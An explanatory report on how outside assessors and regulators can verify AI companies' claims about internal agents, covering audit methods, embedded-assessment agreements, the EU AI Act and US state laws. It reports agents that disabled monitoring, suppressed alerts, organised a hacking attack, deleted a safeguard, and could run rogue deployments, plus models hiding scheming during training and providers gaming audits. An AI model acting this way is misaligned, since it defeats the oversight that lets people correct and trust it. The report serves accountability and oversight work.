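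*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it checks only a random path through the network, from the output back to the input. At each point on the path, the verifier confirms that the claimed value is consistent with the weights and the values that fed into it. The method assumes that the company committed to the right model's weights, so the assessor would still have to establish this, for example by watching staff compute the commitment.

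### Passing the test and failing afterwards

Even if the agents use the model she tested, it may behave differently once deployed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a dishonest provider can exploit this. The provider learns the audit data in advance and designs its training data around them. It then trains the model honestly and commits to it, so all the cryptographic checks pass. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on new data of the same kind. Luck and colleagues examined nine published auditing schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable.

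The remedy is to test the model on data that are independent of both the model and its training. The company should commit to the model before it sees the assessor's tests, and the assessor should write new tests for the next audit. The experiments tested properties such as accuracy and fairness, not the conduct of agents. But a company that knew which trial jobs would lead the coding agent to delete a safeguard could also train it to behave well on those jobs.

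A company can also commit to a training dataset by publishing the root of a Merkle tree over its documents. In the case of the missing filter, the company could then prove that a particular record was in the dataset. Someone would have to search the whole dataset to show that no record contained personal data. The commitment also doesn't prove that the company trained the model on those documents and no others.

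### Excerpts and attestations

Excerpts let readers see some of the evidence, but readers have to trust whoever chose the excerpts. A random sample drawn by the assessor is much better evidence of what is typical than examples the company picked. If the assessor paraphrases the material, readers also have to trust her understanding of it. They have to rely less on her understanding if she asks a second person with the right clearance to compare the paraphrases with the originals, and publishes how often that person disagreed with her paraphrases.

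Attestations are the weakest substitute because they depend on the company's honesty and on how carefully it checked. OpenAI attested to the Hugging Face investigators that it had wiped an earlier message board when it replaced the software service on 6 July. The investigators had seen only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI also attested that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator rights, and 6 July. They couldn't check either statement against the deleted messages.

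An attestation is more useful when its wording is specific enough to be proved wrong. OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted is a good example, because a single removed passage would contradict it. The statement about critical steps is weaker, since OpenAI decided which steps counted as critical. OpenAI could have stated how many transcripts it had from those ten days, how it searched them and what it found. The investigators could then have asked to see a random sample of the transcripts.

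### Describing what a redaction removed

An assessor's report may lose more material before publication. To judge what was removed, she needs to see both the redacted and unredacted versions of anything the company publishes in redacted form. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's (2026) review of a later Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, included a synopsis of the redactions made for the public version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR considered five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and tried to indicate wherever its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

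A summary statement on the first page, like the one on the Hugging Face report, is quicker to read but leaves more to the assessor's judgement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that deciding which redactions to note was "a subjective judgment call", and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers therefore know that METR considered the conclusions sound, but not how much of the support for them was removed.

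A note beside each important redaction can tell readers more. Suppose the company in the coding job removes a figure from an assessor's report. She could describe the gap in any of these ways:

| Note | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| "Text removed." | Something is missing |
| "The company removed the number of agents that can change the monitoring software, for security reasons." | What is missing and why |
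| "The company removed the number of agents that can change the monitoring software, for security reasons. Our conclusion that too many can do so rests mainly on this number." | Which conclusion a reader can't check |

If the removed figure weakens the conclusion, the assessor should say so in the note. The assessor should also give the number and total length of the redactions, which requires no judgement about their importance.

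A less exact description can sometimes replace a secret. In the Hugging Face report, one agent tells another how much of its computing budget it has left, and the published message reads "[large remaining budget]" in place of the figure. Readers can still understand why the other agent handed over its work, but they can't estimate how much computing power the agents needed to organise the attack. Anyone studying that would need the original number.

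## Audit rights granted by agreement

An assessor can put notes like these in her report only if her agreement with the company allows it. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from their public summary, and according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organisations could not disclose the redactions on their own. Readers therefore can't tell how much is missing or whether it matters.

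In a voluntary inspection like this one, the assessor has only the rights the company agrees to, and the company may grant some more freely than others. OpenAI let these reviewers read internal code but kept much more control over what the public learned.

### The parts of an audit right

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research institute GovAI published in September 2026, sets out seven questions that a company and an assessor should settle before they start: which systems and practices the assessor examines, how the assessor gathers information, how long the assessment lasts, when it takes place, which terms govern it, what the public learns, and who hears about serious problems.

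A contract states the answers as separate rights. For each right, the table gives GovAI's recommendation and what an assessor of the coding job might be unable to do without it.

| Right | GovAI's recommendation | What she might be unable to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and model alignment | Ask why the integrator can change the monitoring software |
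| Material | The same access as staff who do similar work, plus any other relevant material she requests, unless the company has a specific reason to refuse | See the history of the shared notes file |
| Staff | Interviews and access to internal messaging channels | Learn about a folder that nobody logs |
| Duration and timing | Continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Check in October that a repair made in September still works |
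| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter, with the assessor in control of the text | Tell the public that a safeguard failed |
| Redaction | Only narrowly defined sensitive information, with a statement of whether the cuts affect the conclusions | Tell readers which conclusion rests on a missing number |
| Escalation | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body | Get a decision if the team responsible won't restore the filter |

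The right to request more material may be the most valuable, because an assessor can't list everything she needs before she starts. In the coding job, she would ask for the four transcripts, find the coder's note, and only then realise she needed the history of the notes file. If the contract gave her only a fixed list of records, she would have to negotiate again for the history. Under GovAI's rule, the company would have to hand it over or explain why not. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no such right, and received most of their transcripts only because OpenAI chose to supply them.

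GovAI prefers continuous assessment because internal systems change often. In the summer review at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it during the review, and the public summary did not appear until 22 October. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards. The reviewers had not verified these fixes, which an assessor still working there could have tested.

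Publication is harder to agree on because a company may refuse an assessment that could embarrass it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore considers an exit clause, which would let the company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. Suppose ten companies accept such assessments and three of them block unfavourable reports. Readers would see seven reports and know that three more had been withheld. If the purpose and dates were also secret, readers would not know about the other three assessments. GovAI recommends that companies have no power to block findings, which is the better rule, though an exit clause might be a reasonable concession to secure a first assessment at a reluctant company.

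Companies also worry about lawsuits. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to produce a consultant's forensic report. A court could likewise demand written findings about a company's agents. GovAI suggests that assessors notify the company of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. In return, the company could promise not to sue assessors for good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

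Assessors might also take what they learn to a competitor. A cooling-off period, during which they can't work for competitors, reduces this risk. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. GovAI points out that an assessor under such a rule could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

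Escalation has received less attention in practice. METR's public account of its three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 described no formal procedure for escalating serious findings. Anthropic fixed one of the problems within a day of METR finding it, but if Anthropic had refused to fix it, METR would have had no agreed way to take the matter further. GovAI proposes sending serious findings first to someone like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, then to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the safety committee of OpenAI's board. It would eventually add a government body for the worst cases, but acknowledges that this may be difficult while assessments remain voluntary.

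These recommendations draw on banking, nuclear power and other industries, and on two short assessments at AI companies. GovAI knew of no outside assessment that had tested a developer's security controls and permissions for internal agents, although it considers this one of the three essential areas. The recommendations are well argued, but few have been tried at an AI company.

### The agreements up to September 2026

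Under earlier agreements with OpenAI, METR needed the company's approval to publish the 2025 review of the methods behind gpt-oss-120b and an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR had better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it non-public information and answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. METR could publish without their approval. Anthropic also let a METR researcher, David Rein, test its monitoring from the inside for three weeks, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

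METR concluded that at all four companies, AI models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. In a rogue deployment, agents run without permission and pursue goals of their own, such as acquiring more computing power. METR also found that the companies differed in how thoroughly they tracked internal use of computing power, which affects how likely they would be to notice such a deployment. METR tested live monitoring only at Anthropic, and relied largely on the other three companies' own answers about their monitoring.

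During the same period, METR reviewed risk reports that Anthropic had written about its own models. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed Anthropic's redaction decisions against four criteria, including scope.

The review at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. An OpenAI escort accompanied them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The reviewers said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

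The limits on publication also affected what other researchers knew. In September, GovAI counted the investigation of the Hugging Face attack as the second embedded assessment at a frontier developer. The monitoring review had started a week before that investigation, but its public summary came out a month after GovAI's count.

After the attack, the chief executives of both companies promised much more access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access."

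OpenAI then published its own priorities and principles on 22 September. Under them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. They would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. Companies would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

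A promise to let assessors "challenge our assumptions" leaves open what they may publish. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with such dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

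### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of assessor. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Those in the top tier also have employee-like access, and METR is so far the only assessor in that tier.

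OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It agreed a separate scope with each organisation rather than using tiers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (top tier) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
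| Middle tier at Anthropic | Varies | More information than the lowest tier | As for METR |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
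| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Under OpenAI's general rules, which include time to fix problems first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, tests, results and staff | Can't publish results about models that are only for internal use |
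| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers who analyse models with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. It can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a reward, so METR's assessment of a reinforcement learning run at OpenAI is important. METR can set its own priorities and choose its own experiments within that run, but studying one training run can't show what OpenAI's agents do at work. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. It has also agreed in principle to let METR assess its monitoring, but the two have not yet settled the scope of that second assessment.

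METR's terms at Anthropic are much broader because they cover the company's practices as well as its models. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If the missing filter had been Anthropic's, METR could have asked the engineer, the safety team and the auditors about it without Anthropic's approval for each conversation.

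Accounts of Anthropic's terms differ on whether METR can see certain material. CNA's longer report puts customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits. Its shorter report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists the same categories as grounds for redaction, but includes only "certain" details of architecture. Anthropic may be using the categories both to limit access and to redact, since METR's staff could learn restricted details in conversation. The difference is important for architecture because an assessor who can read about a new design but not publish the details can still tell the public that it makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An assessor without that access has to infer this from the model's behaviour.

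Apollo's terms create a similar problem with what employees tell it, because Apollo can publish that information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a group of agents writes to a folder nobody logs. Apollo could look for the folder in the source code or in agents' transcripts, if its access extends to them, and publish what it found. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

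This rule has a reasonable purpose, because staff can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to answer for every remark. It may also lead Apollo to check things it would otherwise take on trust. But it gives OpenAI considerable control over facts that employees know but nobody has written down, and those facts are the main reason to interview anyone.

Apollo will test four claims in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing flagged behaviours and access to its monitoring systems. One claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Flagged cases could refute this claim, but to support it, Apollo would also need at least a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

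### Criticism of the terms

Much of the criticism of OpenAI compared its terms with Altman's promise. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it cites come from the companies' announcements.

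Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in an NPR story that Boise State Public Radio published. Internal chat could be especially useful for inspecting agents, because engineers may discuss an odd run there long before anyone writes an incident report. However, it also contains personal messages and plans unrelated to safety. A company could limit access to channels about its agents, their monitoring and incidents, although assessors might then miss relevant discussions elsewhere.

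thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious omission, since OpenAI's September document had asked for a check on whether staff followed the conditions of its safety cases. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

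Goodfire's independence is a separate concern. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's work will probably be more useful for improving OpenAI's models than for helping outsiders judge whether they are safe.

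OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list and have a way to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

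This reply is partly right. No industry standard existed, and an assessor who can examine saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run has more access than most earlier evaluators had. But OpenAI had detailed proposals to work from, including GovAI's and METR's, and Anthropic had announced much broader terms a month earlier. The lack of a standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised. The better defence is that these are pilots, and OpenAI has already said that Transluce will have broader access in its next assessment, which will last about eight weeks in early 2027.

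Critics of Anthropic's terms mostly doubted that METR's team was big enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of experience.

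Whether six people are too few depends on more than headcount. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and few people consider that pointless. But those inspectors have the regulator's powers behind them, and a reactor changes much more slowly than a set of AI agents. METR's six can also use AI models to read for them, though with the weaknesses that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack encountered. A team this size can probably investigate a few questions well in a quarter, but it can't watch the whole company, so readers need to know which questions it left out.

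The other concern is that both companies choose their own assessors. There is good evidence that this has not silenced METR. In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the section did not "adequately support" its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic later gave METR the broadest access of any assessor.

SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. SecureBio may well be as frank as METR, but it has more reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic, which will decide how much SecureBio may see and publish next time. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing criteria for moving up a tier that don't include how favourable the findings were.

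### Whether employee-like access is enough

Altman's promise, Anthropic's terms and GovAI's recommendations all use an employee's access as the benchmark for an outsider's. An assessor with employee-level access can verify a company's claims about its agents only if the company's own staff can see the evidence they need, the assessor can see it too with the same permissions, she recognises what matters in it, the records are complete and genuine, and the public can rely on what she reports.

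Employees often can't see all the evidence they need. In the clearance table for the coding job, nobody had the right to search every team's transcripts for removed safeguards, so an assessor with the same access as the safety researcher couldn't do so either. GovAI partly avoids this by matching assessors' access to that of staff who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers, and by letting assessors ask for more. Without the right to ask for more, assessors would face the same limits as the company's own staff.

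Some evidence may also no longer exist when the assessor arrives. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough to assess the risk of scheming. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that scheming can become more common during training and then disappear from view because the model has learned to describe its reasoning innocently. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine earlier versions, training records, the rewards the model received and how the developer responded to warning signs. If a company didn't keep the earlier versions, neither its staff nor an assessor can examine them. OpenAI's terms are relatively strong here, since both Apollo and METR can examine saved versions from training.

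An outside assessor with the same permissions as an employee may still learn less, because much of what staff know comes from meetings, chat and years of working together. Employees may also censor themselves when an assessor is present, or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the assessor can't read. Private interviews and a clear instruction to staff to share information would help, though a contract can't make employees trust a newcomer.

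Even people with full access can misjudge what they see. The section of Anthropic's risk report that METR criticised relied on a survey about how staff used a model. Anthropic's staff had all the data, but METR, which could read the same survey results, thought they didn't support Anthropic's conclusion because of the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys.

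A second case is Hacker-Opus, a version of Claude that Anthropic trained to seek rewards. Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in it, although it showed a strong tendency to join a simulated Hugging Face attack. An assessor with access to the model could have concluded that it was safe if she relied on those tests, because access lets her collect evidence only if she also runs the right test.

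The volume of records adds to the problem. By reading about eight cases a week each, METR's six people could cover every case that Anthropic's monitoring sends to a human reviewer, but they could not read the far larger number of transcripts that are never sent to one.

An assessor with an employee's permissions is least equipped to check that records are complete and genuine, because employees rarely have to prove this about their company's logs. An engineer reading the gateway log to fix a bug can assume that nobody has rewritten it, but an assessor checking the company can't. She needs safeguards that few employees have, such as copies of the log's cryptographic hashes held outside the company and a second record written by a separate team. Unannounced checks, which regulators use in food safety and nuclear safeguards, would also help, and an assessor already in the building could make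 them without the burden of an unplanned visit. An employee's permissions include none of these rights, so the contract has to list them.

Working inside the company makes some deceptions harder. An assessor can read the logging software, watch it run and compare a manager's description with what engineers tell her. To mislead her, the company would have to keep its systems, documents and staff consistent for months. This protects well against careless or selective reporting, but less so against a well-organised attempt to hide something.

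Finally, an assessor may become convinced that a claim is true but be unable to show others why. Employees normally can't publish their findings, so assessors need publication rights in addition to employee-like access. METR has strong publication terms at Anthropic, but its November report on the company's research speed was still heavily redacted.

GovAI suggests having a colleague who doesn't work at the company review the embedded team's findings, which would make errors and excessive closeness to the company less likely. A second organisation with the same access would be a stronger check, because it could examine the original evidence and publish its disagreement. Both checks would still depend on the company's permission. A check that didn't would require somebody to have the power to demand the unredacted evidence, and a company can't be relied on to grant that power voluntarily.

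## Audit rights granted by law

A government can give inspectors the power to demand evidence, but most AI laws are modeled on product regulation, so a company's duties begin when it puts something on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that this model suits internal systems badly, because a company may rely on one for years without selling it. For anyone inspecting internal agents, a law's usefulness depends on who may inspect, what they can demand, what happens if the company refuses, and whether the law covers systems that only the developer uses.

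### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale threats to public health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these risks can come from developing and using a model as well as from selling it. The Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

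Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. The request must specify the information and set a deadline. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not have this power. In the coding job, an official could ask for the four transcripts if she needed them to judge how the company managed its model's risks. After finding the coder's note, she could send a second request for the history of the notes file.

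Article 92 lets the AI Office, a department of the Commission, conduct its own evaluation of a model when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In July 2026 the Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The access the Commission requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access may match or exceed what the provider's employees have, so officials could ask for a search that no single employee has permission to run.

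The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This stops the provider from working out what they suspect. It also removes a record that could later settle a dispute about whether an evaluator damaged or copied something, so the Commission may use this power only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It must consider any contracts the experts had with AI providers, including those not under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo, which know providers' internal systems unusually well, would both have agreements to declare. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but a provider could object to their appointment on these grounds.

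Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently refuses information or access, or supplies misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, though that order would have little effect on a company that never planned to sell the model.

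The Commission must protect business secrets, so the public may receive a redacted account. But a company can't withhold evidence from the Commission merely because the public shouldn't see it, and the Commission decides what to disclose.

Article 92 concerns access to a model, so an official who wanted agents' transcripts and messages from last month would probably rely on Article 91. Neither article mentions private interviews with staff or unannounced visits, and neither requires a company to produce a log that it never kept.

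### Whether an internal model is on the market

The AI Act doesn't say explicitly whether these powers cover a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

The first argument against covering internal deployment comes from the Act's wording. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", but to general-purpose models only when the provider places them on the market. Its definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a provider's duties also shouldn't apply when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing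 a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

Pistillo's best counterargument comes from the same recital. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An agent is such a system because it combines a model with instructions and tools. By this reasoning, a company that starts using agents internally has placed the model behind them on the market.

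This is a strong argument against the claim that internal use is always exempt, but it doesn't show that all internal use is covered. If using any agent internally counted as placing its model on the market, the recital's exception for internal processes would cover almost nothing. The Commission's *General FAQ* takes a middle position, treating a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission will base its enforcement on this interpretation, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

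The coding job shows how hard the test could be to apply. The company might argue that its agents weren't essential because the engineer could have rewritten the program herself. But the missing filter let personal data into a training run, and if some of that data belonged to people in the EU, the agents' work may have affected their rights. The Commission's power to investigate could then depend on a fault that it would be unlikely to discover without investigating. Kwon and Casper describe the general problem that regulators may need information about an internal system to establish their authority to request it.

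Pistillo notes that the Act can also apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. A developer that runs agents in California and sends the results to engineers in Dublin might therefore be covered, but the case for coverage is weaker if all the engineers are in California.

The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Another recital distinguishes this from product-oriented research, without defining either. Pistillo looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By that analogy, Anthropic's 30,000 agents look closer to production than to scientific research. But Pistillo also mentions EU data protection law, where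 scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. A court that used this broader definition could exempt much more of what AI companies do.

These distinctions would have mattered after the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, the Commission could request information about that model, which ran about 5% of the agents. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI was testing at the time and says it never intended to release. The Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market or goes into service, so OpenAI would have a strong argument that the research model was exempt. But agents on the two models used the same message board, so a request about GPT-5.6 Sol could still reveal much of what the research model's agents did.

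The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, fills part of the gap. According to Kwon and Casper, its signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. For a model that stays internal, however, regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety processes, because detailed reports on individual models are due only when a company places a model on the market.

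### Summaries for California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, explicitly cover developers' internal use of their own AI models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of these risks.

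| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Registration of developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None |

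An official who reads these summaries still can't inspect the agents. Kwon and Casper point out that the companies don't have to include the underlying test data or incident logs, and that neither law provides an independent way to check the companies' claims. Suppose the company in the coding job reports that its agents can't disable their own monitoring, but the integrator's permission settings allow it to change the monitoring software. The official couldn't use the reporting rules to obtain those settings.

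The missing filter would probably not appear in a summary, because SB 53 addresses catastrophes, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Training a model on personal data without permission is a serious fault, but not a catastrophe in this sense.

Both laws also require companies to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Using tens of thousands of agents would surely qualify, but it is less clear whether using four would, even if they had permission to change the code that trains every future model. Companies set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure, so a series of small increases in an agent's permissions might never trigger one.

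A company that breaks SB 53's reporting rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These provisions give companies a reason to be accurate, but the state would need other evidence to discover that a summary was false.

A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give officials much deeper access by requiring developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a powerful model internally for years in breach of the bill, and that officials would probably not find out unless an employee told them.

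### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers or violations of the law. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for developers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

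In the coding job, the law would cover the safety researcher but probably not the engineer, who works on making programs faster. But the engineer is more likely than the researcher to know about a shared folder that nobody logs. California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reasonably believed the company was breaking a law, but keeping incomplete logs may not be illegal.

SB 53 also limits protection to reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, which leaves out outside assessors. An employee who gives METR information she could lawfully give the Attorney General may therefore have to rely on her company's agreement with METR for protection. This gap is relevant to the dispute over the three dismissed OpenAI researchers, but whether OpenAI treated them lawfully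 also depends on what they disclosed and on other employment laws.

State lawmakers could close the gap by protecting employees who answer an outside assessor's questions about a danger, provided the company has already admitted the assessor. Companies would reasonably want this protection to exclude trade secrets unrelated to the danger.

### Required audits and voluntary promises

Two California bills from 2025 deal with auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. A developer could avoid inspection by not seeking certification. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. That could make auditors more trustworthy, but the bill wouldn't give them any right of access.

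Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Outsiders would then no longer have to wait for an invitation to inspect these systems, but an auditor could check whether agents had stayed within their permissions only with records from the whole year, not just policies and test results.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) reports that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire support its Accord commitments, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

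The Accord may therefore have made it harder for companies to refuse assessments altogether. But it creates no enforceable right, because it doesn't empower anyone to go to court or impose a penalty when a company breaks its promise. If OpenAI ended Apollo's access, Apollo could complain publicly or rely on its contract, but it couldn't sue under the Accord.

If a company falsely claimed to be keeping its public commitments, a state might sue it for misleading the public. The state would need evidence that the claim was false.

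### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is making a claim of this kind against OpenAI. He opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed the company for evidence later that month. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office says the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

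The published accounts describe claims under general public nuisance and unfair competition laws, not SB 53. Bonta calls the attack one of at least 80 cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internally deployed agents had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. No court has yet tested these allegations.

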